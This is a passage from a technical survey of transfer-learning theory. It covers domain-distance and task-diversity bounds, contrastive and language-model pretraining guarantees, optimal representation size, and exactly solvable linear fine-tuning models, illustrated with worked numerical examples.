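Suppose that source and target inputs come from the same distribution and that the source labels are $y = f(x)$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Pretraining has produced an encoder that has $f$ among its features. The target labels come from $g = -\alpha f$ instead, with the same noise, where $\alpha$ is any positive number. A standard distance between two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when a few samples are enough to show which distribution they came from. Here it equals

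$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert f-g\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{(1+\alpha)^2\,\lVert f\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\lVert f\rVert^2$ is the average of $f(x)^2$ over the inputs. With $\lVert f\rVert^2$ and $\sigma^2$ both equal to 1, the distance is 2 for $\alpha = 1$, 50 for $\alpha = 9$, and 5,000 for $\alpha = 99$. The new head has the same job each time, which is to multiply one existing feature by one number. Fitting that number to $n$ target examples leaves an excess error of about $\sigma^2/n$, whatever $\alpha$ is. The datasets can therefore be as far apart as one likes while transfer stays just as easy.

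In this set-up, with a fixed amount of noise, a small distance means that $f$ and $g$ nearly coincide, so even the old predictor will do. A large distance does not show whether transfer will work. The published theorem is sound for the KL divergence but wrong for the Dudley metric, which it claims can also grow without limit, although that metric never exceeds 2. The paper's plots for a solvable linear network also show that transferability did not rise as either the KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance, another common choice, shrank.

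### Shared features: the task-diversity bound

The other line of theory starts from the encoder. As Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, recount, Baxter gave the first general bounds of this kind in 2000. He assumed that nature draws tasks at random from a population of tasks that share features. Maurer and colleagues followed in 2016 with a limit on the new task's error that shrinks like

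$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{t}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $t$ is the number of source tasks and $m$ the number of target examples. The number of examples per source task does not appear. If ImageNet counts as one task, the first term is 1 whether it holds a million photographs or a billion. Within that framework the result can't be improved, because even perfect knowledge of 100 randomly drawn tasks leaves some doubt about what the 101st will need. In practice, though, people pretrain on few tasks with a great many examples each, and more examples do help.

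Tripuraneni and colleagues dropped the random draw. They assume instead that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs and that the source tasks are diverse, in a sense they define. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess error on the new task is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

Excess error is error above that of the best possible rule, which uses the true encoder and the true head. The symbols are:

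- $\mathcal{H}$, the set of encoders that training can choose from (in the domain-adaptation bound the same letter stood for whole predictors), and $\mathcal{F}$, the set of heads;
- $C(\cdot)$, the complexity of a set, which for simple models grows roughly with the number of adjustable weights;
- $t$, the number of source tasks, and $n$, the number of examples of each;
- $m$, the number of target examples;
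- $\nu$, the diversity of the source tasks, which is near zero when they leave unused some feature that the new task needs.

Learning happens in two stages. In the first, the learner fits one encoder and $t$ heads to all $nt$ source examples, choosing the combination with the lowest average training error. It throws the heads away. In the second, it freezes the encoder and fits one new head to the $m$ target examples. The first term of the bound covers what the first stage got wrong about the encoder, and the second covers the difficulty of fitting the head. A learner that ignores the source tasks has to find encoder and head from the target data alone, and its limit is about

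$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

Set all hidden constants to 1 and take an encoder of complexity 1,000,000, heads of complexity 100, 100 source tasks with 1,000,000 examples each, and 10,000 target examples:

| Case | Encoder term | Head term | Limit on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, $\nu = 1$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Transfer, $\nu = 0.1$ | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Training from scratch | – | – | 10 |

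If the error runs from 0 to 1, only the limit of 0.20 rules out any values. Lowering the limit for training from scratch to 0.10 would take 100 million target examples instead of 10,000, which is how the theory explains the benefit of pretraining. When the diversity $\nu$ falls by a factor of ten, the learner needs 100 times as many examples per source task to get back to the same encoder term, and when $\nu$ is zero, no number of source examples is enough. If the target data are the mug group's 100 demonstrations, counted as 100 examples, the head term alone is 1.0.

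Setting the constants to 1 understates the limit. In the form that separates encoder from heads, the theorem for the first stage has a factor of 4,096 and another of $\log(nt)$, which is about 18 here. Restoring both raises the limit on the first stage's error to roughly 8,300, before dividing by $\nu$. That is too large to certify an actual encoder, though theorists usually care about how a limit shrinks with more data and make little effort to keep such factors small.

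The figure of 10 for training from scratch is also an upper limit, so the gap between 10 and 0.20 doesn't prove positive transfer. In He, Girshick and Dollár's experiments with 10,000 training images, an object detector trained from scratch matched the pretrained one, although it had millions of weights to fit. Counting weights makes training from scratch look worse than it is, so the theory overstates the value of pretraining when there is a moderate amount of target data.

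### What diversity measures

The formal definition of $\nu$ compares two errors for every wrong encoder that training might have picked: its average excess error on the source tasks, and its excess error on the worst new task of interest. Both are measured with the best head for each task. The source tasks have diversity $\nu$ if the worst-case error never exceeds the average divided by $\nu$, plus a small allowance. A high $\nu$ means that an encoder can't do well on the source tasks while missing something a new task needs.

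For linear heads, if each row of a matrix $A$ is the true head of one of the $t$ source tasks, then $\nu$ is, up to a constant, the smallest singular value of $A^\top A / t$. Suppose there are just two features, an object's colour and the angle of its handle, and 100 source tasks that each use one of them with weight 1. If 50 tasks use colour and 50 use the angle, $\nu$ is 0.5. If 99 use colour and one uses the angle, $\nu$ is 0.01. If all of them use colour, $\nu$ is zero, and a target task that depends on the angle, such as hanging a mug, gets no guarantee however many photographs the source tasks contain.

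With $r$ features and heads of length 1, the same arithmetic limits the smallest singular value to at most $1/r$, because the heads' fixed total is divided among $r$ directions. For 384 features the limit is 0.0026, which would raise the encoder term in the table from 0.10 to about 39. The value can be near 1 only if we consider just the new tasks that resemble the source tasks, and an encoder limited to those tasks would not be general-purpose.

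### One pretraining task or a thousand

An ImageNet classifier learns a single task, and so does a language model that predicts missing words, so literally $t = 1$. *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (Zhao, Chen and Du, 2022) gets around this by treating the classes within one task as the source of diversity. It measures that diversity by $\tilde\nu$, the smallest singular value of the last layer's weights, which turn features into a score for each word. The paper proves that the excess error after transfer shrinks like $1/(\tilde\nu\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ now counts all the pretraining examples, whereas ordinary supervised learning gives $1/\sqrt{m}$. Since $n$ is normally far larger than $m$, pretraining gives a smaller error bound unless $\tilde\nu$ is tiny.

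Shimizu (2026), in *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data*, uses the same idea to justify a common practice in economics, where researchers feed the features of a pretrained network into a statistical model. A classifier with $T+1$ classes amounts to $T$ tasks, each comparing one class with a fixed reference class. When both heads are linear, Shimizu's main condition is that the target head must be a combination of the source heads. (Further conditions relate the two distributions of inputs.)

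BERT's large version has 1,024 features and about 30,000 possible tokens, so its output weights can, in principle, cover every feature direction. An ImageNet ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but only 999 class comparisons, so its heads cover at most 999 of the 2,048 directions, and the smallest singular value over all of them is zero. ResNet-50 features still transfer well to many tasks. Either those tasks need only the covered directions, or features the theorem doesn't cover are useful too. Having many classes makes a large $\tilde\nu$ possible but doesn't guarantee it, because thousands of words that need nearly the same output weights add little.

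A photograph of a mug has the same category label whichever way the handle points, so the 999 comparisons don't train the encoder to record the angle. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) formalizes this by defining, for any set of future tasks, the coarsest grouping of inputs that still allows every task to be solved. Adding tasks can make this grouping finer but never coarser. If an encoder gives the same features to two inputs that need different answers, no head can separate them.

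Their experiments show that source accuracy doesn't reveal the loss. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and gave one network in each pair an extra training objective that encouraged it to keep a chosen set of distinctions. Over nine pairs, the two networks differed by an average of 0.0036 in performance on the source task, but by 0.17 on new tasks with few labels. On further tasks that needed the kept distinctions, the advantage was again 0.17 with few labels. With all the labels it was 0.02, which they could not distinguish from zero. Such objectives help most when target data is scarce, if someone has guessed the right distinctions in advance.

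Models like DINOv3 fit the theorem even less well. They train without category labels, so they have no list of source tasks and no obvious matrix of heads to examine.

### The other assumptions

The bound by Tripuraneni and colleagues assumes that inputs for every task, including the new one, come from one distribution. An encoder trained on public Instagram photographs and then used on a robot's camera breaks this at once. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning*, remove the assumption for linear heads and split diversity into two measurable parts:

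$$\frac{1}{\nu} = \mu_X\,\mu_F$$

The factor $\mu_F$ is large when the target head depends on a direction that the source heads barely use. $\mu_X$ is large when the source inputs rarely vary in ways that matter on the target inputs, and it equals 1 when all the distributions are the same. If both are 10, $\nu$ is 0.01. If the source and target inputs do not overlap, the source tasks give no guarantee, even when all the heads are identical.

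Zhang and colleagues also allow examples that depend on one another, such as successive moments of a robot's motion. If the dependence fades quickly enough, it raises the minimum amount of data needed before the bound applies but leaves the bound itself unchanged. Earlier work had shown this for linear systems, including some that learn by imitation. Their rate has no square roots because they study squared error and assume that each label is the output of a true rule plus random noise. With the worked example's figures and constants of 1, each term falls from 0.10 to 0.01, though the two values aren't directly comparable because squared error is on a different scale.

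*Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) shows that both parts of the coverage requirement are necessary. No learner can recover a shared direction that no training task uses, and training doesn't constrain the features where there are no training inputs. A new camera angle is an example of the second problem, because the encoder will output features for the new view but the theory doesn't limit what they are.

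A further assumption is that a true shared encoder exists, that it lies inside the class being trained, and that every task is a simple head on top of it. Nobody can check this for photographs and robot arms. Frozen DINOv2 gave no gain on LIBERO, which suggests that the assumption can fail. Theorists have loosened this assumption too. In a linear model, *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (2025) lets the target's ideal representation lie some distance from the one at the centre of the source tasks. Shimizu requires only that one encoder approximate both tasks well, and adds the approximation error to the final limit. This makes the theorem more realistic, but the approximation error is hard to know beforehand. In the mug example, it would be the error left over when the best possible web-photograph encoder is used to guide an arm.

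The theorem also assumes that training finds the encoder and heads with the lowest possible training error. Real training takes many small approximate steps and stops when the budget runs out. This gap between theory and practice is probably the least damaging one. Zhang and colleagues note that an imperfect optimizer adds a separate error term to the bound, and Shimizu allows small optimization errors at both stages. For linear encoders, *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) proves that a method using only gradients matches the best known rate up to logarithmic factors.

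The task-diversity bound applies equally to every encoder with low source error, whichever one training finds. Kornblith, Shlens and Le's ImageNet networks had nearly the same source accuracy with and without label smoothing, but their frozen features performed very differently on new tasks. The bound can allow for this difference only if $\nu$ is small, which makes the bound loose for every encoder it covers.

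Tripuraneni and colleagues prove their theorem only for frozen encoders and list fine-tuning as future work. On LIBERO, DINOv2 helped only when fine-tuned, so their theorem does not cover the method that worked there.

### Estimating whether the assumptions hold

A group choosing an encoder would want to know which sources are relevant to its task. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) proves a limit on learning this from the data. It shows that adaptation, which means doing as well as a learner told in advance how closely each source relates to the target, is impossible in general, even if the same classifier is best for every task. Sharing a best classifier is a stronger assumption than sharing an encoder, so the result also applies when tasks share only an encoder. Adaptation requires extra assumptions about how the tasks are related.

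Such assumptions make some checks possible. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that estimates diversity for one particular encoder. The best linear head is fitted for each task, and the estimate is the average error on the source tasks divided by the error on the target. A low value suggests that the encoder does well on the source tasks but badly on the target. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the right value when the labels contain no noise and the examples are independent, and they expect it to be biased otherwise. The estimate also requires labelled data from every source task, so it can't be used for most downloaded encoders.

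Shimizu's test needs no source data. It runs the same target analysis with several encoders that differ only in how they were pretrained, for instance in the random seed. If the source task determines the features that the target needs, the results should agree up to sampling noise. A larger disagreement is evidence against transferability. In a simulation, the final estimates were visibly biased when the source signals about the relevant features were weak, and centred on the true value when those signals were strong.

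Agreement between encoders is weaker evidence than disagreement. Ten encoders trained on the same web categories with different seeds could give matching results on the mug task because none of them encodes the angle of the handle.

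## Why training without labels can produce useful features

The task-diversity theorems need labelled source tasks, and DINOv3 and GPT-3 had none. An image encoder like DINOv3 learns to give similar features to two crops of the same photograph, and a language model learns to predict words from the surrounding text. Neither training task uses the categories that a later user will care about. A theory of why such training helps must therefore assume something about how the later labels relate to the unlabelled data, because no features would help predict labels assigned by coin flips. The accounts below differ mainly in that assumption and in whether anyone could check it before collecting labels.

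### The contrastive objective

Contrastive learning starts from a photograph and makes two random variations of it, called augmentations, by cropping, recolouring or blurring. These two form a positive pair, $x$ and $x^+$. Augmentations of other, randomly chosen photographs serve as negatives, $x_1^-, \dots, x_n^-$. The encoder $f$ turns each image into features, and the product $f(x)^\top f(x^+)$, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up, measures how similar two images' features are. Let $s^+$ be this similarity for the positive pair, and $s_i$ the similarity between $x$ and the $i$-th negative. The usual loss is the average of

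$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,s_i - s^+}\Big)$$

With one negative, the loss is 0.13 if the encoder gives the positive pair a similarity of 2 and the negative a similarity of 0, and 0.69 if the two similarities are equal. Lowering the loss therefore makes the encoder's outputs for two crops of the same photograph more similar and its outputs for different photographs less similar. DINOv3 also learns by matching views of one image, but it uses no negatives, so the theorems in this section don't cover it directly.

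### Hidden classes

*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) assumes that images come from hidden classes, such as "dog" or "tree", and that a positive pair is two images drawn independently from the same class. It also assumes that later tasks involve telling some of these classes apart.

Under these assumptions, a low contrastive loss implies a low classification loss. Consider a simple classifier that averages the features of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the most similar average. The contrastive loss makes the same comparison, except that one random member stands in for each average. A single member is a noisier reference than the average, so switching to averages can only lower the expected loss. With one negative per pair, and leaving out sampling error, this gives

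$$L_{\text{class}} \;\le\; \frac{L_{\text{contrast}} - \tau}{1-\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the chance that the negative happens to come from the same class as the pair. The left side is the loss on an average two-class task. (Both losses use logarithms to base 2, so equal similarities cost 1.) With 100 equally common classes, $\tau$ is 0.01, and a contrastive loss of 0.20 limits the classification loss to 0.19.

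With only two classes, half of all negatives share the pair's class, and the loss penalizes the encoder for giving them features similar to the pair's. Arora and colleagues construct a case in which an encoder that separates the classes perfectly has a higher contrastive loss than one that maps every image to zero, because the first encoder's features also contain a large component unrelated to class.

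An experiment on CIFAR-100 tested the theory by drawing each positive pair from one labelled class, which guaranteed that both images shared a class, as the theory assumes. With a classifier based on each class's average features, the contrastive encoder was 92.0 percent accurate at telling two classes apart, against 95.9 percent for an encoder trained on the labels. On the harder task of choosing among all 100 classes, which the theorem does not cover, it scored 25.0 percent against 67.3 percent, with each average taken from five labelled images.

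The independence assumption fails in practice. Two crops of a photograph show the same dog on the same lawn, whereas two images drawn independently from the class "dog" would almost always show different dogs.

### Images as a graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, replace independence with a weaker condition. They treat every possible augmented image as a point in a graph. Two points are linked if augmenting the same photograph could produce both, and the link's weight is the probability that augmenting a random photograph twice produces that pair. Two photographs of French bulldogs may look quite different, but a chain of other possible bulldog photographs can connect them, each sharing a possible augmentation with the next. Such chains rarely lead from a dog to a cat, so the classes form clusters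 in the graph even without labels.

For a small example, suppose that only four images can occur as crops: a mug's handle, a mug's rim, a kettle's spout and a kettle's lid. Of all photographs, 45 percent show only a mug, 45 percent only a kettle, and 10 percent both. A crop from a photograph of one object shows either of its parts equally often, and a crop from a photograph of both shows any of the four parts equally often. The chances for the second crop of a positive pair, given the first, are then:

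| First crop | Handle | Rim | Spout | Lid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug handle | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Mug rim | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Kettle spout | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Kettle lid | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

HaoChen and colleagues use a variant of the contrastive loss whose minimum they can calculate:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

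Its best features are the leading eigenvectors of the graph's rescaled table of weights, which are the patterns that change least along the links. With two features per image, one of the equivalent best encoders gives both mug crops the features (1, 0.95) and both kettle crops (1, −0.95), for a loss of −1.81. An encoder that grouped the handle with the spout and the rim with the lid would have a worse loss of −0.19. The second feature's sign therefore separates mugs from kettles, and one labelled crop is enough to learn which sign means "mug". But the unlabelled training helps only with labels that follow the clusters. No head can tell the handle from the rim, for example, because their features are identical.

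The general theorem limits the error of the best linear head. Up to constants and logarithms, the limit is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the lowest error rate any rule could achieve when guessing a photograph's class from one augmentation. In the example it is 0.05 if half of the photographs with both objects are labeled "mug". A handle comes from such a photograph 10 percent of the time, and the guess "mug" is then wrong half the time. The other quantity, $\rho$, measures how tightly connected each cluster is. If there are at most $m$ clusters, any division of the graph into $m+1$ parts leaves some part with at least a share $\rho$ of its link weight leading outside. With an $\alpha$ of 0.0001 and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the ratio $\alpha/\rho^2$ is 0.01. If $\rho$ falls to 0.01, the ratio is 1 and the limit no longer constrains the error.

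The proof uses the fact that labels seldom change along a link when $\alpha$ is small. Any function that seldom changes along links is close to a combination of the graph's slowest-changing patterns. Minimizing the loss makes the encoder's features equal to those patterns, up to a linear change that a head can undo, so a linear head can come close to the labels. The encoder needs more than twice as many features as there are clusters, and the number of labelled examples the head needs grows with the number of features, not with the number of weights in the encoder.

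Estimating $\alpha$ takes labels, and although $\rho$ can in principle be estimated without them, the graph contains every image that could occur. Two photographs in a real dataset almost never share an augmentation, so a graph built from the dataset would be nearly empty. The theorem relies on the network to extend what it learns from the dataset to the full graph, and assumes that the network can represent the best features.

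### Two encoders with the same loss

The limit of $\alpha/\rho^2$ applies to every encoder that minimizes the loss, whatever its architecture. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a result can't explain the success of contrastive learning in general. In its example, an input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label depends only on a few entries at the start. An augmentation leaves those few unchanged and multiplies all the others by a random number between 0 and 1. This looks like an ideal augmentation, since it changes only entries that don't affect the label.

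| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, bad | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The two constructed encoders have the same loss, yet one solves the task and the other does no better than guessing. The trained encoder with the worst loss is the most accurate of the three. (Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.)

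The bad encoder exists because shrinking a number never changes its sign, so each augmentation can be traced to exactly one input. No two inputs share an augmentation, and the graph splits into disconnected pieces with one input each. Suppose we shuffle which input gets which of the good encoder's features. Augmentations of one input still agree and different inputs lie as far apart as before, so the loss stays the same, but the features are now unrelated to the labels. Saunshi and colleagues prove that such a shuffle exists whenever augmentations never overlap and the features are few compared with the inputs. Any bound that depends only on the loss and the augmentations must then allow an error close to 50 percent. A linear encoder can't carry out an arbitrary shuffle, and they prove that its error on this example is small if its loss is close to the lowest that a linear encoder can reach.

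An encoder can reach a lower contrastive loss and still learn less useful features. In one experiment, researchers added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 picture so that every augmentation identified its source. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which have little built-in knowledge of images, reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet-18 but classified at close to chance. The ResNet, whose layers detect local patterns anywhere in an image, did not rely on the extra pixels and classified well. On news articles, a simple encoder that only counts words reached about 90 percent accuracy, while more flexible networks did badly under some augmentations. With the full standard set of image augmentations and ordinary training, the three image architectures performed alike, so the loss is not always a poor guide.

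Overlap is one assumption that researchers can test without task labels. Within each CIFAR-10 class, Saunshi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 5,000 images a new augmentation came from, a test that would work on any unlabelled collection. The classifier was right more than 99.5 percent of the time, which suggests very little overlap. They calculated that if the whole graph had so little overlap, HaoChen and colleagues' limit would be informative only for an encoder whose loss was extremely close to the minimum. But the graph covers all possible images, and overlap should grow as similar images fill the gaps between those 5,000, so the result raises doubts about the theorem without refuting it.

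Later work accounts for the network's architecture. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) proves that a network of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. The encoder can therefore work with far fewer features than the data has clusters. This helps explain why a ResNet can succeed where the earlier bound is vacuous, but predicting that success requires knowing beforehand that the labels follow the clusters the architecture favours.

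In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) assume that hidden factors, such as position or lighting, generate each image, and study when an encoder recovers all of them, not just the class label. Their theorem assumes that the factors lie on a sphere. If positive pairs can differ in every factor, and small changes are more likely than large ones, the encoder with the lowest loss recovers the factors up to a rotation. If the augmentations always leave some factor fixed, a distorted encoder has a lower loss than any encoder that recovers the factors.

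The experiments on synthetic data measured recovery by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true factors that a linear function of the features explains. With a plain network, $R^2$ fell from at least 0.99 to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of five data-generating processes when one factor was held fixed within each pair. Encoders built to reverse the generating process raised it to 0.88 or more, but that process is unknown for photographs. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet's lead over a plain network grew as the augmentations became weaker, which fits the theory but doesn't test recovery directly.

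This condition conflicts with what classification needs. HaoChen and colleagues want augmentations that preserve an image's class, so that a mug never becomes a kettle, but such augmentations violate the condition. Zaliaduonis and colleagues leave estimating the violation from data to future work, so their assumption can't yet be checked on real images, even with labels.

### Predicting words

For language models, the link between pretraining and task can be more direct. Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is positive. If the words "This movie is" are added to the end of the review, a good next-word predictor gives "good" a higher probability after a favourable review and "boring" a higher probability after a bad one. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, call a task natural if a linear function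 of the true next-word probabilities solves it. They prove that if a model's prediction loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, a linear head on the model can solve such a task with an extra error of at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.04 to 0.01 therefore halves the bound on the extra error.

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora confirmed on film reviews and news topics that the probabilities of a small set of words were enough for classification, but that test needs labels. Measuring a model's prediction loss doesn't require labels, though $\varepsilon$, the gap between that loss and a perfect model's, remains unknown because nobody knows how predictable text would be to a perfect model. The theorem also ignores architecture, which they considered too hard to analyse.

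Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, instead start by assuming that text comes from a hidden Markov model. At each position the text is in a hidden state, such as "praising" or "complaining", which determines the probability of each word. The next state depends only on the current one. The label is a yes-or-no answer that depends linearly on the probabilities of the hidden states, given the text. The language model they analyse predicts a missing word from all the other words, as BERT does, rather than predicting only the next word. They also assume that pretraining is perfect, so the model outputs the exact probability of each possible missing word.

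Take a vocabulary of three words and two hidden states:

| Word | Probability when praising | Probability when complaining |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| the | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose the model gives a missing word a 0.4 chance of being "good", 0.2 of being "bad" and 0.4 of being "the". Only a mixture of 75 percent praising and 25 percent complaining fits these numbers. A linear head can calculate this mixture, because dividing the difference between the chances of "good" and "bad" by 0.4 gives the difference between the chances of the two states (0.5).

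Let $W$ be the table of word probabilities for each hidden state, $q$ the probabilities of the hidden states given the rest of the text, and $G$ the model's output. Then $G = Wq$. If no column of $W$ is a linear combination of the others, some matrix $W^\dagger$ recovers $q = W^\dagger G$. The theorem therefore requires at least as many words as hidden states. Wei and colleagues expect real text to violate this condition, because hidden-state models describe language better when they have more states.

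Training a prompt as well as a head relaxes the requirement. The user keeps the model frozen and learns a few input vectors to place before the text. In the theory, a suitable prompt rules out the hidden states that don't matter to the task, so only the columns for the remaining states must be independent. Wei and colleagues simulated text with 10 symbols and between 4 and 30 hidden states, and prompts helped most when the states outnumbered the symbols. When they also gave the text a lasting memory, for things like the subject or sentiment of a passage, a head that could select informative positions reached nearly 100 percent accuracy.

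A researcher can fit a hidden Markov model to unlabelled text and count its states, but needs labels to learn whether the task depends on them. The theory treats the pretrained model as a black box, so it covers heads and prompts but not fine-tuning.

### How many features to keep

In the accounts so far, an encoder needs enough features to capture what the labels depend on, but each extra feature gives the head more parameters to fit. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best number of features exactly in a simple model. Pretraining is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the unlabelled data vary most. The learner keeps the top $m$ of these, projects the labelled inputs onto them and fits a linear regression.

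Each input has $p$ numbers. The data vary equally in all directions, with variance 1, except for one main direction with variance $\lambda$. The target is a linear function of the input plus noise. Njaradi and colleagues solve the model for large $p$, with $n_u$ unlabelled and $n_l$ labelled examples. The prediction error has a part due to signal that the learner missed or misattributed, and a part due to noise that the regression fitted by mistake. The noise part is proportional to

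$$\frac{\min(m/n_l,\,1)}{\left|m/n_l - 1\right|}$$

With 100 labelled examples, this factor is 0.11 for 10 directions, 1 for 50 and 9 for 90. It becomes very large when $m$ is close to $n_l$, then falls as $m$ grows past $n_l$, reaching 1 for 200 directions. But 100 examples can't determine 200 coefficients, so more of the signal is lost.

Compression does better when unlabelled data are plentiful, labelled data are scarce, and the task depends mostly on the main direction. With fewer than about $p/(\lambda-1)^2$ unlabelled examples, the top direction found by PCA is unrelated to the true one. For $p = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 3$, that threshold is 250 examples. If the target depends only on the main direction, that direction is the same in both datasets, and the learner keeps a single direction, then by the formulas for PCA, 1,000 unlabelled examples leave 25 percent of the predictable variation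 unexplained, and 10,000 leave 2.5 percent.

A large representation wins in two other situations. If both kinds of data are scarce, PCA can't tell which directions matter, so discarding any of them is a gamble. If labelled data are plentiful, the regression can estimate every coefficient and discarding directions only loses signal. Let $S$ be the squared length of the target's weight vector divided by the noise variance, and $a^2$ the share of that squared length that lies along the main direction. With unlimited unlabelled data and more labelled examples than dimensions, keeping everything is at least locally optimal once

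$$n_l > p\left(1 + \frac{1}{S(1-a^2)}\right)$$

For $p = 1{,}000$, $S = 4$ and $a^2 = 0.5$, that takes 1,500 labelled examples. If $a^2$ is 0.9, it takes 3,500, and if the task lies entirely along the main direction, no number is enough. Noisier labels also increase the number needed.

The number of unlabelled examples needed to replace one labelled example varies. Njaradi and colleagues calculate the exchange rate as the fall in error from one more unlabelled example divided by the fall from one more labelled example, using the best representation size. At a rate of 0.01, 100 unlabelled examples replace one labelled one, and at a rate of 2, one unlabelled example replaces two labelled ones. The rate exceeds 1 over a broad range of moderate to large unlabelled datasets.

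The benefit of unlabelled data depends on how many directions the learner keeps. If it keeps one, it has a single coefficient to fit, which takes few labels. Most of the remaining error then comes from estimating that direction wrongly, which only unlabelled data can correct. If it keeps all $p$ directions, it discards nothing, so unlabelled data have no effect.

Njaradi and colleagues checked the pattern on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout pretraining. They compressed the models' features with PCA and trained linear heads to judge the sentiment of film reviews. With 2,000 labelled reviews, models that had trained longer benefited from stronger compression, while with larger labelled sets, keeping nearly all the components worked best. But with about 100 reviews, a large representation was again best. They attribute this to a weak match between the task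 and the main directions of the features, so a user with 100 examples can't assume that a small representation is safer.

Unlabelled data show how strongly their main direction stands out, but it takes labels to measure how closely that direction matches the one a task depends on. That match also determines whether pretraining helps at all in Yao, Wang and colleagues' *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). The paper studies models that learn from a weaker model's labels, where the target is a nonlinear function of one direction with no linear or quadratic trend. It proves that if the number of examples is only proportional to the number of dimensions, gradient descent from random weights makes no progress in high dimensions, even with correct labels. The earlier upper bounds did not prove that training from scratch fails. Starting from the main direction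 of the unlabelled data works if that direction is close enough to the task's. For three example nonlinearities, the proof covers starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the task's direction, and simulations succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees.

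## Models of fine-tuning that can be solved exactly

Some theorists study networks so simple that they can calculate, rather than only bound, the errors of both a transferred network and one trained from scratch, averaged over random datasets. They then train more realistic networks and look for the same pattern. The simple networks leave out most of what makes real ones useful, so theorists usually compare the direction of an effect rather than its size.

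### Two tasks and the angle between them

Tahir and colleagues solve the simplest case. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answers for the source and target tasks are two different weighted sums of these numbers, $\beta_s^\top x$ and $\beta_t^\top x$. The target labels also contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Both weight vectors have length 1, so the angle $\theta$ between them determines how similar the tasks are. The tasks are identical at 0 degrees and unrelated at 90. The measure of performance is average squared error, and always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

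The network is a deep linear network, which multiplies the input by one matrix after another with nothing nonlinear in between. However many layers it has, it can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, like linear regression. It is still worth studying because its layers learn features during training.

Take two layers, $f(x) = x^\top W_1 W_2$, where $W_1$ is a $d \times d$ matrix and the head $W_2$ is a single column. Pretraining starts from tiny random weights and has unlimited source data, so the network learns $\beta_s$ perfectly. If the gradient steps are small enough, training never changes the matrix

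$$W_1^\top W_1 - W_2 W_2^\top$$

This difference starts near zero because the initial weights are tiny, and it stays near zero, so $W_1^\top W_1$ nearly equals $W_2 W_2^\top$ throughout training. Since $W_2$ is a single column, $W_2 W_2^\top$ contains only one direction, and $W_1$ must end up with only one direction too. That direction is $\beta_s$, because the network computes $\beta_s^\top x$. All $d$ features are then multiples of $\beta_s^\top x$, and the encoder has discarded everything else about the input.

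A head on this frozen encoder can only choose a multiplier for that number. The best multiplier is $\cos\theta$, which leaves an error of $\sin^2\theta$ however much target data there is. Estimating the multiplier from $n$ noisy examples adds a little more:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{frozen}} = \sin^2\theta + \frac{\sigma^2 + \sin^2\theta}{n-2}$$

The error of the network trained from scratch depends on $\gamma = n/d$, the number of target examples per input dimension:

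$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{sc}} = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma) + \dfrac{\gamma\sigma^2}{1-\gamma} & \gamma < 1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma - 1} & \gamma > 1 \end{cases}$$

With fewer than $d$ examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and training finds the shortest one. On average, the examples determine a share $\gamma$ of the target and miss the other $1-\gamma$. The rest of the error comes from fitting noise. With more than $d$ examples, only the error from noise remains.

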